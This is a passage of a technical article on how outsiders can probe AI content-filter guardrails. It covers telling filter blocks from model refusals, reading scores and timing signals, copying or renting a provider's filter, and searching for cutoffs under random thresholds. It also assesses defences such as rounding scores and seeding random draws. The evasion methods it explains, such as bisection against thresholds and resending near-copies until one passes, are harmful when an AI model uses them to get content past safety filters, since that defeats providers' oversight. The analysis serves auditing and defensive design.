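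An application can turn down a request because the filter blocked it or because the model declined to answer. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the refusals that people credit to a guardrail actually come from it. When their filter blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the model never received the request, so no request could count as both a block and a model refusal. They counted blocks by looking for that exact message, and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers.

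The figures in the title are the share of all refusals that came from the text filter WildGuard in three experiments. Each combination of model and attack used 100 harmful requests.

| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
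| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the second row, for example, the filter blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34, so the filter's share is 28 out of 62, or 45%. The third row could not occur in a real service, because a filter that could detect the disguised requests would already have defeated the attack. It shows that when researchers test a filter with information it would lack in use, the filter seems to account for nearly all the requests stopped.

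The share does not measure how much harm the filter prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. The main figures come from one filter and two open models, so other systems will have different figures. But the pattern held in 20 further test conditions, for which the researchers had registered predictions in advance.

In another comparison, with the harmful request in an image, two protected systems looked almost equally safe, refusing 100 and 91 out of 100 requests. A filter that could read images produced 99 of the first system's refusals. The second system's filter read only text and produced none, so a prober who recorded that system's 91 refusals as blocks would have mistaken the model's behaviour for the filter's. Text-only filters also let through every harmless image, so they had no cutoff for images.

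A prober who can't tell the model's refusals from the filter's blocks finds only the lower of the two cutoffs. Suppose the model refuses everything from severity 5 up and the input filter blocks everything from 7 up. The prober finds a cutoff of 5. If the customer then relaxes the filter to block only from 9 up, the prober still finds 5 and concludes that nothing has changed.

Customers can usually tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model. Google's service, for instance, gives developers a reason code when an answer ends. One code means the adjustable filter stopped the answer, and another means a fixed protection against prohibited content did. A refusal written by the model should carry the same code as any other finished answer. If the provider allows it, a customer can also run the test items with the filter switched off to see which ones the model refuses by itself.

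End users have to rely on indirect signs to tell blocks from refusals, but these can be quite reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackett and Garraghan, who used signs such as response times and style and achieved an F1 score of 98 out of 100.

### When the filter changes

A measured crossing point can also go out of date, especially in a service like AWS's, where the classifiers change periodically. Google ties its adjustable filter to the model version and gives it no version number of its own. When a customer moves to a new Gemini model, the filter may change too, and the new model may refuse different requests. A prober who then finds a different cutoff cannot tell from the version number whether the filter or the model caused the difference.

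Other services disclose less. Three of the five that Hartmann and colleagues tested gave no date for the underlying model. The researchers repeated two of their three experiments about three months later and got consistent results, so the services' overall error rates seem to have been fairly stable over that period. The services could still have changed their decisions on individual items near the boundary without affecting those rates much.

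Even an update that improves a filter can move its crossing points. Hu corrected the overconfidence of the general-purpose models with temperature scaling, a standard method that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. This reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. No decision changed, because the cutoff was 0.5 and temperature scaling doesn't move scores across 0.5. With a different cutoff, decisions would change. At a temperature of 3, which is within the range Hu found, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.68. If a provider made this correction and a customer left the threshold at 0.7, the filter would pass an item it used to block.

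The simplest way to notice such changes is to periodically resend a fixed set of items from both sides of the crossing point. If the replies change, the filter, the model or the customer's configuration has probably changed. The filter may have changed for other wordings and topics even if these replies stay the same.

### What a probe can establish

A customer can often tell which of a service's four settings is active by submitting test items with known ratings and reading the reason given for each block. The exact shape of the boundary matters little because the items are far from it.

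An outsider who sees only whether the application answered can establish a local crossing point. An accurate report of one would be narrow: "On 3 December, in English, this application answered item 6 in our series and refused item 7." To support a broader claim about the filter, the prober has to repeat the search with other wordings, languages and topics and find that the crossing points agree. If they differ, reporting their spread is more accurate than reporting their average.

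Someone who wants to get one particular text past the filter may need only a local crossing point. An auditor who wants to describe how the filter treats the public would usually learn more from error rates on a large, varied sample than from searching for a cutoff.

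## What do the filter's replies give away?

A reply of "blocked" or "allowed" gives a prober at most one bit of information. Most hosted filters return much more to their customers, such as the category of harm, a severity level or a numerical score. End users see these details only if the application passes them on. If it doesn't, a prober can still often recognise a block by the wording or speed of the reply, and anyone who can rent the same filter can study its full replies without sending any messages to the target application.

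### How much one reply can reveal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reply with N equally likely values carries log2(N) bits. The table shows the most information one reply from a hypothetical filter can reveal, depending on how much of the result the provider returns. The filter scores every item from 0.00 to 0.99 in each of four categories.

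| What the reply contains | Example | Possible replies | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | blocked | 2 | 1 |
| A label, and the category that caused a block | blocked for violence | 5 | 2.3 |
| A level for each category | violence medium, the rest safe | 256 | 8 |
| A score for each category, cut to one decimal place | violence 0.6, the rest 0.0 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| A score for each category, with both decimal places | violence 0.63, the rest 0.02 | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |

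Real replies carry less information than the maximum, because some replies are much more common than others. If a filter blocks 1% of ordinary messages, an allowed/blocked label carries only about 0.08 bits on average. A prober gets close to the full bit per label by choosing items near the cutoff, as in a bisection.

Not all the bits concern the cutoff, either. A score describes the item, and a thousand scores without decisions would leave the threshold unknown. Scores paired with decisions can narrow it quickly. If the filter allows an item that scores 0.46 and blocks one that scores 0.53, the threshold must be one of the seven values from 0.47 to 0.53. Two decisions without scores could at best have narrowed 100 positions to about 25, and only if the prober had ranked the items in the same order as the filter. With scores, the prober can read that order from the replies.

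### Why two scores can beat any number of labels

Scores help even more if the prober wants to know how the filter calculates them. Take the earlier example of a filter that considers only severity (x) and alarming vocabulary (y), and suppose the prober knows that the score is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights, a and b. An item with x = 5 and y = 5 scores 0.50, and one with x = 2 and y = 8 scores 0.44:

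5a + 5b = 0.50

2a + 8b = 0.44

The only solution is a = 0.06 and b = 0.04. No number of labels could establish these values, because doubling both weights and the threshold would leave every decision unchanged. The prober can work out the ratio of the weights from labels, but would have to locate at least two points on the decision boundary, using several queries for each.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied the same idea to real prediction services. Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability p. The sum equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so every score gives the attacker one equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 scores are usually enough to find them all. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts. They used 650 queries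 to copy a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input.

With labels alone, copying simple two-class models took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. Copying a small neural network took about 108,000 labels, and the copies agreed with the originals on 98% to 99% of inputs. Many of today's guards are language models with billions of parameters, so a prober can't solve for the weights and can at best train an approximate copy. Copying should still take fewer queries with scores than with labels, though the ratios from 2016 may not hold.

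### What the large services return

Commercial filters vary in how much detail they return, from levels to precise scores. For its standard filter, AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists a confidence level for each category and the action taken. Microsoft returns a severity level and whether the filter blocked the item, even for items that pass. OpenAI has a separate moderation service, which returns an overall flag and, for each category, a flag and a score (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

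| Service | Result for each category | Does the reply include a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, standard filter | one of four confidence levels | yes |
| Microsoft | one of four severity levels | yes |
| Amazon, newer interface | one of six severity scores | no |
| OpenAI | a score | yes, as a flag |
| Google | a level and a score, for both probability and severity | yes |

Amazon's standard reply can also include the filter strength the customer has configured, so anyone who sees that field has no need to search for the setting. With the newer interface, AWS leaves the threshold to the customer's own code, so the reply cannot reveal it.

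Google says its scores are rounded to one decimal place, but the scores in the sample replies on the same page have about eight digits. A customer could check which is right with one request. The extra digits can help locate the filter's cutoffs. One sample rates a severity of 0.28487435 as low, and another rates 0.30782545 as medium. If both come from the same scale, the boundary between low and medium lies between those two numbers. Rounded to one decimal place, both would be 0.3, and a reader could conclude only that the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

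OpenAI returns scores but does not publish the cutoffs for its flags. *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post in the company's developer forum, notes that they are not 0.50 and includes a guess that OpenAI tuned them by hand. Withholding the cutoffs gives little protection, because a category's cutoff must be above the highest unflagged score and no higher than the lowest flagged one. A customer with enough ordinary traffic could probably narrow it down from the logs, without sending any test items.

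### What reaches the end user

All these fields go to the customer's application, which decides what to do with them. In *New feature*, a thread in the same forum about scores that accompany the model's answers, one commenter explains that the scores are meant to help developers decide whether to show an answer to users. A well-built application hides the fields from users and displays a short apology.

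Applications sometimes reveal more than the developer intended. When Microsoft blocks a prompt, the application receives an error with status code 400 and a sentence that names Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. The sample program in Microsoft's tutorial prints this error text on the screen. That helps developers learn how the filter works, but if they leave it in a public application, users whose prompts are blocked can see which company's filter it uses.

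A sample of the full error on Microsoft's community site shows the severity level for each category and the name of a blocklist the customer had written, "ChineseBlockList". An end user who saw this would learn that a list of forbidden terms, not the severity threshold, had caused the block.

### Unintended signals

An application that hides every field may still reveal that a filter blocked the message. Three kinds of signal can give this away:

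- **Status codes and format.** A web service reports success or failure with a numerical code. A block may produce a different code from an ordinary answer, or add a field that is otherwise absent.
- **Stock wording.** A filter usually returns the same sentence every time, while a model tends to vary its refusals.
- **Response time.** A block on the input can arrive sooner than an answer because the model never starts writing.

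Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, used these signals to detect whether an unknown system had a guardrail and to tell the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals. Separating the two gives each reply three possible outcomes (answered, refused by the model or blocked by the guardrail) instead of two, which raises the maximum information per reply from 1 bit to about 1.6. More importantly, it keeps a prober from mistaking the model's cutoff for the filter's.

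*Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, a security company that took part in the research, describes tests in which researchers combined nine guardrails, six styles of blocking and three language models into 162 systems. Using 40 prompts per system, ten of them harmless, the method detected every guardrail and reported none in systems without one. Status codes and similar technical signals alone revealed only 67% of the guardrails, because some styles of blocking did not change them. A language model that read only the replies detected 86%, but also reported a guardrail in 33% of the unprotected systems.

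Response time was the weakest signal because an unprotected model sometimes gave a short answer to a harmful prompt, and that answer arrived as quickly as a block. The detection rate was perfect, but the researchers assembled the test systems themselves, and the figure of 33% suggests that very few were unprotected, perhaps one for each model. The method might do worse on a live application whose developer had tried to hide the filter.

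A developer can remove the clearest signals fairly easily by using the same status code and format for blocks and the model's own refusals. Wording is harder to disguise. A prober who sees exactly the same sentence ten times can reasonably suspect a filter, although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a looser match would count some of the model's refusals as blocks. The developer could also vary the message and delay blocked replies, but honest users whose requests are blocked would then wait longer too.

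### Learning the setting and the filter's identity

The two-query search for which of four settings is in use depends on knowing how the filter rates the test items, which an outsider normally has to guess. If the application includes the filter's ratings in its replies, the outsider no longer has to guess, because a reply such as "medium, allowed" gives both the rating and the decision.

The stock message may identify the provider. Where it doesn't, the filter's behaviour can sometimes reveal which filter it is. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, identified each of four open-source guards with perfect accuracy in systems they had built themselves. The result held when a system had one guard on its input and another on its output. The method also recognised two guards that other developers had derived from one of the four, so it could help a guard's owner detect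 unauthorised copies.

These results provide little evidence about the large hosted services. Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters or external moderation services, and they describe identifying a closed, proprietary filter as a harder problem. They also tested only four candidates. A prober who has no candidate in mind, or whose candidate isn't available to study, has nothing to compare the system with.

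### Did researchers copy a filter or a whole chat system?

A working copy of a filter is more useful to a prober than knowing which filter an application uses, because the prober could query the copy without limit. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, report copying the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. That rate does not measure how often a copy made the same decisions as a hosted content filter. Agreement on 92% of decisions would be a serious warning to providers.

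The researchers could see only each chat system's final output, which reflects the model's training as well as any separate filter. Their definition of a guardrail includes safety rules that developers train into the model itself. To get feedback for training the copy, they asked the chat system to rate answers from 0 to 6, partly by how closely the answers resembled what it would have written. A chat model can give such ratings without a filter, so they are evidence of the model's judgement, not of a filter's threshold.

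The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so it does not measure blocking either. Two systems could agree on nearly all the questions and still block different items.

The copies did less well in a more direct comparison, in which Yao and colleagues had other models rate the toxicity of the copies' and the originals' answers. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, one of these judges gave the copies scores about two to eight times as high as the originals'. For ChatGPT, the original scored 0.025 and the copy 0.201. On a second set of prompts the gap was smaller, and another judge rated the copies slightly less toxic than the originals. The copies therefore captured some of the systems' caution but were not equivalent to them.

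The study shows that someone with a small budget can train a model to imitate part of a commercial chat system's safety behaviour, but not how closely anyone can copy a hosted filter or how much that would cost. Zhang and colleagues showed that a system's refusals may come mostly from the model, so a result for the whole system cannot be treated as a result for the filter. A better test would send the same varied items to a filter and its copy and count how often their decisions differed, especially near the threshold.

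### Renting the same filter

A prober who knows which service an application uses may not need a copy of the filter, because they can open their own account and query the filter directly. OpenAI's moderation service is free to use, within a rate limit. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, one advantage of the newer interface is that customers can request a check without first setting up a guardrail. In their own account, the prober sees everything a customer sees, including levels or scores, and can test as many items as the account allows.

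Only the last step has to involve the target. To find the violence setting of a shop's chat assistant, a prober could rate 200 items in their own account, pick one at each level and then identify the setting with two messages to the shop's assistant. The shop would see almost nothing unusual. If the shop and the prober use the same provider, the provider might notice the 200 graded items, but they would be in a different customer's account from the shop's.

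Some attackers may not need even those two messages. *Input threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, notes that preparing an attack on a similar model requires no queries to the target. The attacker sends only the finished input. For someone who wants to get one item past the filter, this is more useful than knowing the exact setting.

The rented filter can give different results from the target's. The target may use an older version, a different configuration or its own list of blocked terms, and it may send the filter a whole conversation instead of one message. The target's model can also refuse an item that the filter passes. A prober whose item passes in their own account would still have to try it on the target to be sure it gets through.

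Auditors and researchers also benefit from renting, since they can measure error rates on thousands of items without burdening anyone's live application or risking the suspension of a user account. A company that offers its filter only as part of its own product avoids this exposure, because probers have to query the product itself, where the company can see the queries and decide how much to reveal.

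### Does it help to return less?

The obvious defence is to round the scores, replace them with levels or remove them. OWASP recommends giving no more detail about confidence than the task requires. Less detail should make it harder to estimate decision boundaries, copy a model or adjust an input step by step. A prober can use exact scores to see whether a small change of wording moved an item towards the threshold, while a label changes only when the item crosses it.

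The experiments on rounding are mostly old, and they measured model copying, not threshold probing. In 2016, Amazon's general prediction service returned scores with 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on one family of classifiers. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Rounding gave more protection to decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests. For several trees, rounding to three or four places severely reduced the attack's success.

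*ES Attack* (2020) tested rounding scores on neural networks that classify images. Rounding to two decimal places gave no protection, and the copies' best accuracy rose by about half a percent on average. Rounding to one decimal place weakened the attack but didn't stop it. This is plausible because a score with two decimal places still carries up to 6.6 bits, compared with one bit for a label, and an attacker who trains a copy combines thousands of replies.

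Rounding does more to limit how precisely a prober can locate a cutoff. If the filter allows an item with a rounded score of 0.5 and blocks one with 0.6, the threshold can be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.65. Testing more items with the same rounded scores would not narrow this range much, unless the prober had some other way to rank them. But rounding is useless if the prober knows that customers choose from only a few thresholds, such as low, medium and high, because the rounded scores are enough to tell them apart.

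A filter that returns no scores still returns a label, which is enough for bisection. OWASP acknowledges that attackers can still estimate confidence by making small changes to an input and watching whether the output changes. It also makes an exception for cases where the attacker can use the same or a similar model elsewhere. This exception covers any filter the public can rent, so a shop that hides scores from its end users gains little against a prober who can see them through their own account.

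Hiding the scores from customers as well would close that route, but customers have good reasons to want them. A developer may want to block the worst items, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer and let the rest through, which requires at least three outcomes. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the scores for logging, audit trails and review queues. When AWS introduced its scoring interface, it argued that an agent may take dozens of steps to fulfil one request, each with a different level of risk, so a single setting rarely suits them all. Scores also help explain mistakes. If a filter blocks an order for safety equipment, the developer needs to know which category was responsible and how far its score exceeded the threshold.

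Much of this works with coarse scores. Six values are enough to separate blocking, review and approval, and to set stricter thresholds for riskier steps. Precise scores mainly help with sorting a long review queue or choosing a threshold on the developer's own data. A reasonable compromise is to give customers a modest number of levels by default, offer precise scores to those who can show a need for them, and give end users a plain message without technical fields. The last measure has almost no drawbacks. The first two help a company more if its filter is hard to obtain elsewhere than if it rents the filter to anyone with an email address and a payment card.

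## Does a random threshold stop the search?

A random threshold slows the search for a cutoff but does not stop it. If chance reverses one reply in five, a prober needs about 47 queries on average to find a cutoff among 100 levels, compared with seven when every reply is reliable. Unlike a fixed threshold, a random one will also let through an item it usually blocks if someone sends it often enough. The provider can prevent this by blocking more of the items it would otherwise allow, but some of those items will come from honest users.

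### A band instead of a line

Philips's US patent 6,415,040 describes an early random threshold, designed for a watermark detector. The detector calculates a score for how strongly the watermark is present. It always reports a watermark above an upper limit and never does below a lower one. Between the two limits, its answer is random. In a content filter, reporting a watermark would correspond to blocking. The Justia patent database lists the patent under a misleading title, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*.

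The simplest version tosses a fair coin for every score in the band, but this gives away the band's upper edge. An attacker who starts with a clearly marked image and gradually weakens the mark will get a "not found" soon after crossing y2. The patent therefore lets the probability rise with the score, either in a straight line:

P(block) = (y − y1) / (y2 − y1)

or along a raised cosine, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and that the inventors found worked best:

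P(block) = 1/2 − 1/2 × cos(π × (y − y1) / (y2 − y1))

The table shows how often a filter with a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would block an item under each rule.

| Score | Fair coin | Straight line | Raised cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.61 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a prober starts at a score of 0.60 and goes down by 0.01 at a time. On average, the filter first lets something through after two steps with the fair coin, about five with the straight line, and about seven with the raised cosine. The smoother curves hide the edge of the band better, but the prober still learns within a few queries that they have entered it.

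One version of the design adds a random number to the score and compares the sum with y2. This has the same effect as drawing a new threshold between y1 and y2 for every query, so a random band and a random threshold are equivalent.

According to the Philips patent, the design increases an attacker's workload by several orders of magnitude. That estimate is for removing a watermark, which requires the attacker to measure the effect of every pixel through tiny changes near the threshold. Finding a cutoff takes much less information.

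### How much longer the search takes

Ordinary bisection still finds the band. It ends with an allowed item just below a blocked one. The filter never allows anything above y2 or blocks anything below y1, so this pair must lie inside the band or at its edge. If the band covers 20 of 100 levels, seven queries are enough to get within about ten levels of its middle. To hide the cutoff better, the provider would need a wider band, which would leave more decisions to chance.

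A prober who wants a more exact answer has to repeat queries and average the replies. The calculation is easiest if every reply has the same chance of being wrong, say 20%, independently of the others. If the prober then sends each item 13 times and takes the majority reply, that reply is wrong about 0.7% of the time. A seven-step bisection done this way takes 91 queries and has a less than 5% chance of ending in the wrong place.

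Most of those repeats are unnecessary, because the first few replies often agree. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes the standard way to avoid them, which is to stop repeating an item once the evidence is strong enough. For p = 0.2, the prober can stop when one answer is four ahead of the other, which takes between six and seven queries per item on average, or about 46 for the whole search.

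On longer scales it is more efficient not to settle one level before moving to the next. The prober instead keeps a probability for every possible position of the cutoff and tests the level that divides the total probability in half. Each reply raises the probabilities on one side of that level and lowers them on the other. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method of this kind in 1974. As Gu and Xu report, its average number of queries is at most

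(log n + log(1/δ) + log((1 − p)/p)) / I(p)

where n is the number of levels, δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer, and all logarithms are to base 2. I(p) is the information in one reply, in bits:

I(p) = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For 100 levels, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.64 + 4.32 + 2 = 12.96. Each reply carries 0.278 bits, so the limit is about 47 queries. The table covers other amounts of noise. Its first row is the guaranteed figure for ordinary bisection, and the other rows are limits on the average number of queries, with a 5% chance of error.

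| Replies that are wrong | Bits per reply | Queries, 100 levels | Queries, 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 21 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 27 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 47 | 59 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 103 | 131 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 398 | 512 |

Even these figures may overstate how many queries the search needs. Gu and Xu proved a sharper formula that gives about 30 queries instead of 47 for the example above, although it is exact only for very long scales. The search would need hundreds of queries only if the provider gave wrong answers nearly a third of the time, which no provider could do for its most harmful items.

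About half the queries in a search against a random threshold are blocked, so a 47-query search causes about 23 blocks, compared with three or four for an ordinary bisection. The extra blocks may be the most useful effect of a random threshold, provided the service also limits how many blocks an account may cause.

### When the noise depends on the distance

In the Philips design, replies are certain outside the band, fairly reliable near its edges and no better than a coin toss in the middle. Gretta and Price (2023) studied searches of this kind in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. They compare the problem to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population, where tests become less informative as the dose gets closer to the right answer.

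The goal here is to find a level at which the probability of a block is within a tolerance, ε, of some target. Looking for the exact level makes little sense, since a filter that blocks one level 50% of the time and the next 51% of the time is practically the same at both. For a scale of n levels, the number of queries is proportional to (1/ε²) × log n, so halving the tolerance quadruples the number of queries. For a target of 50% on a scale of 100 levels, the main term of Gretta and Price's formula gives about 230 queries for a tolerance of ten percentage points and about 920 for a tolerance of five.

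Those figures are for the hardest case, in which the probability of a block is just outside the tolerance at every level. A filter with a narrow band is easier to search, because replies outside the band are reliable and the prober reaches the band in the first few queries. If the probability of a block rises in a straight line across a band 20 levels wide, a tolerance of ten percentage points requires the prober to land within two levels of the middle, which is more precise than the ranking of real test texts usually allows.

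The prober doesn't need a sophisticated method either. In Gretta and Price's experiments, plain bisection with repeated queries took only 2.3 times as many queries as their algorithm, even on a scale of a billion levels.

Noise near the threshold hardly matters for a filter with only four settings. A prober who wants to know whether a category is set to Low or Medium can choose items that score well inside each level, where the replies are certain. The provider could make this harder only by randomising whole levels, for example by blocking half of all low-severity items.

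### Sending the same item again

Many people who test a filter don't care about the cutoff and only want to get one item through. A random threshold can help them. Suppose the filter blocks an item 90% of the time and makes a new random draw for each attempt. The chance that it blocks ten attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the item has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. After 22 attempts, that chance is 90%. A fixed threshold below the item's score would block it every time.

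The top of the band, y2, is the real cutoff for anyone who keeps trying, because every item scoring below it eventually gets through. The result of a single attempt within the band depends on luck. How much harm this does depends on where the provider puts the band. The table compares three bands, each 0.1 wide and following the straight-line rule, against a fixed threshold of 0.5. It uses one item that the provider would want to allow (score 0.47) and one that it would want to block (score 0.53).

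| Threshold | Item at 0.47: blocked on the first try | Item at 0.53: allowed on the first try | Item at 0.53: allowed at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 0.40 to 0.50 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 0.45 to 0.55 | 20% | 20% | 89% |
| Random, 0.50 to 0.60 | 0% | 70% | almost 100% |

Only the band below 0.5 always blocks the item at 0.53. The Philips patent uses this arrangement, adding random detections below the old threshold and leaving results above it unchanged. But the fixed threshold would have let through every message that such a band blocks at random. If 2% of ordinary messages have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, the filter blocks half of those, or 10,000 extra messages per million. If most messages with such scores are harmless, most of these blocks are false positives.

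The provider could block just as many messages by lowering its fixed threshold to 0.45. It would then block the higher-scoring half of the messages in the random band rather than a random half, and resending a blocked message would not get it through. The random band's only advantage is that its cutoff takes longer to locate, which seems worthwhile only if knowing the exact cutoff would help an attacker a lot.

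### Deciding the draw in advance

The Philips patent describes a defence against repeated queries. If a detector makes a new random draw each time, testing the same image 100 times might produce 90 detections and ten misses, which shows the attacker where on the curve the image lies. The patent's solution is to seed the random number generator with the input, so that the same input always produces the same random number and all 100 tests give the same answer. There was a 90% chance that this answer would be a detection, but the attacker sees only the outcome and can't work out the probability.

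Seeding therefore defeats both averaging and retrying for exact copies, but it fails for near-copies. The seed can come from a hash, a short number that the detector calculates from the whole input. With the kind of hash that security software normally uses, changing a single character changes the result completely. An extra comma gives the sender a new draw but barely changes the score, so trying ten versions with different punctuation brings the chance of success back to about 65%.

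A provider can ignore spaces, punctuation and capitalisation when calculating the hash, but this doesn't undo every rewording. Paraphrases are less convenient for a prober who wants to average the replies, because a new wording can shift the score as well as the randomly drawn threshold, as Pinneri and Louizos found. For someone who only wants to get a message through, a shift in the score offers another chance to pass. Linking near-copies requires a record of earlier queries, which is a different kind of defence.

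If near-copies were impossible, seeding would offer real protection. Gu and Xu cite a similar result about sorting a list with unreliable comparisons. If comparisons can't be repeated, no method can recover the exact order with near certainty, but one method puts every item close to its correct place when fewer than one comparison in 16 is wrong. Even perfect seeding would therefore mainly make a prober's result less precise, rather than hide it.

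The patent also suggests using the score as the seed, so that all inputs with the same score get the same answer. This would be fairer, but it works badly when scores are very precise or very coarse. If the scores have eight digits, an extra comma will probably change the last few and trigger a new draw. If there are only six possible scores, as in Amazon's newer interface, each score gets one permanent draw. The filter would then always block some scores in the band and always allow others, and it might block 0.4 but allow 0.6.

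### Changing the cutoff over time

A provider can also draw a new threshold at regular intervals and apply it to everyone until the next draw. Suppose it picks a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 each morning. The threshold is fixed during the day, so seven queries are enough to find it. The next day's threshold differs from it by about 0.07 on average, a third of the band's width.

Drawing a new threshold each day does little against someone who measures the cutoff and uses the result straight away. It works better against retries because it slows them down. An item that scores 0.58 is blocked on 90% of days, so its sender still has a 65% chance of getting it through within ten draws, but ten draws now take ten days instead of a minute. With a shorter interval, measurements go out of date sooner, but a patient sender gets more chances. If the threshold changes faster than a prober can finish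 a search, the effect is much the same as a new draw for every query.

A provider could also give each account its own fixed threshold. Retrying from one account would then be useless, and a prober would learn only that account's cutoff. However, a prober with ten accounts could still try the same content against ten thresholds.

Each of these schemes leaves some way to get another chance, and each treats different people unequally.

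| When the filter makes a new draw | How to get another chance | Who can get different results |
|---|---|---|
| For every query | send the item again | one person who sends the same text twice |
| For every different text | change a comma or a word | two people who word the same idea differently |
| Every day | wait until tomorrow | people who post on different days |
| For every account | open another account | two people who post the same text at the same time |

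Changing thresholds also make a filter harder to monitor. A customer who resends a fixed set of items to check whether the service has changed would see different results every day and could not tell whether the classifier had changed or only the threshold.

### What happened when researchers attacked random detectors

Watermark researchers were optimistic about randomness at first. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005) proposed a detector that secretly picks many small random subsets of the image data, tests each for the watermark and reports the median result. They tried it on ten images against an attacker who guesses parts of the watermark and watches how the detector responds. When the attacker had guessed ten parts correctly, the average over all subsets rose, which would have confirmed the guess, but the median stayed close to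 zero. In these images, the attack fully succeeded only with 64 to 128 correct guesses, and even 32 would have required searching about four billion combinations. They concluded that randomisation was a necessary tool against such attacks.

El Choubassi and Moulin soon undermined that confidence. In *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006), they designed their own randomised detector, which resisted attacks better but was worse at detecting watermarks. In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007), they presented a successful attack on detectors of this type. In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), they generalised the attack and wrote that randomisation was "not the ultimate answer". They showed how to reduce a randomised detector to an equivalent one without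 randomness, whose weaknesses the randomised detector shares.

The same reasoning applies to a filter with a random threshold. Each reply is uncertain, but each item has a fixed probability of being blocked, which anyone can estimate by collecting enough replies. They can then search for the score at which the filter blocks half the time, as they would for a fixed cutoff.

Changing how the detector calculates its score, without randomising its replies, involves a similar trade-off. El Choubassi and Moulin's *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* gives an example in which the designer deliberately uses a slightly inaccurate statistical model of the image. This reduced the detector's error exponent, which governs how quickly errors become rarer as images get larger, by about 6%. It also cut the information the attacker gained from each measurement by 87%, so the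 attacker would need nearly eight times as many measurements for the same precision. The trade-off favours the defender, but it only delays the attack.

The second Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS-2) gave a similar result. Its detector had countermeasures against this kind of probing, and the organisers at first allowed each internet address only 30 requests a day. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) describes how a contestant got around the countermeasures when the organisers lifted the limit.

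### Noise in image classifiers

The same argument recurred with image classifiers. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) found that a little noise was enough to ruin a leading label-only attack. The paper measured how much the attack had to change an image of a handwritten digit to alter the classifier's answer. Without noise, the median change was 0.006 on the paper's scale. When the classifier gave a random wrong answer to one query in 20, the median rose to 0.022, nearly four times as much.

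A version of the attack that allowed for noise stayed at 0.006 and used only about a third more queries than the original. It uses a noisy binary search to estimate the centre and steepness of the curve along which the answers change. For a filter with a random threshold, these would correspond to the middle and width of the band. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several published defences that randomise the image or the classifier, and found "almost no extra robustness". At high noise levels, however, an attack could need a million queries.

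Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reported more favourable results in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defence adds random noise to every image before it reaches the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 96.6% to 93.6%. Seven kinds of attack failed at most 6% of the time without the defence and between 5% and 69% of the time with it, even though the attackers could average repeated queries. Retraining the classifier to cope with more noise raised the failure rates to between 38% and 87%, with an accuracy of 92.4%.

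Much of the disagreement comes from the number of queries. Qin and colleagues limited most attacks to 10,000 queries, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed as many as the noise required. Noise can make an attack fail within a query limit even if it could succeed with more queries. The attacks also differed, since Qin and colleagues concentrated on attackers who see scores instead of labels.

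Averaging helped some of those attackers much more than others. With a fixed query budget, averaging ten replies reduced one attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, averaging made another attack slightly worse because the repeats used up queries that the attack needed to make progress.

Qin and colleagues found that the defence works well only if its noise is large compared with the changes the attacker makes. One attack almost never failed when the noise and the changes were the same size. A threshold prober can use the same principle by spacing the test items more widely than the band.

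### Adding noise only in doubtful cases

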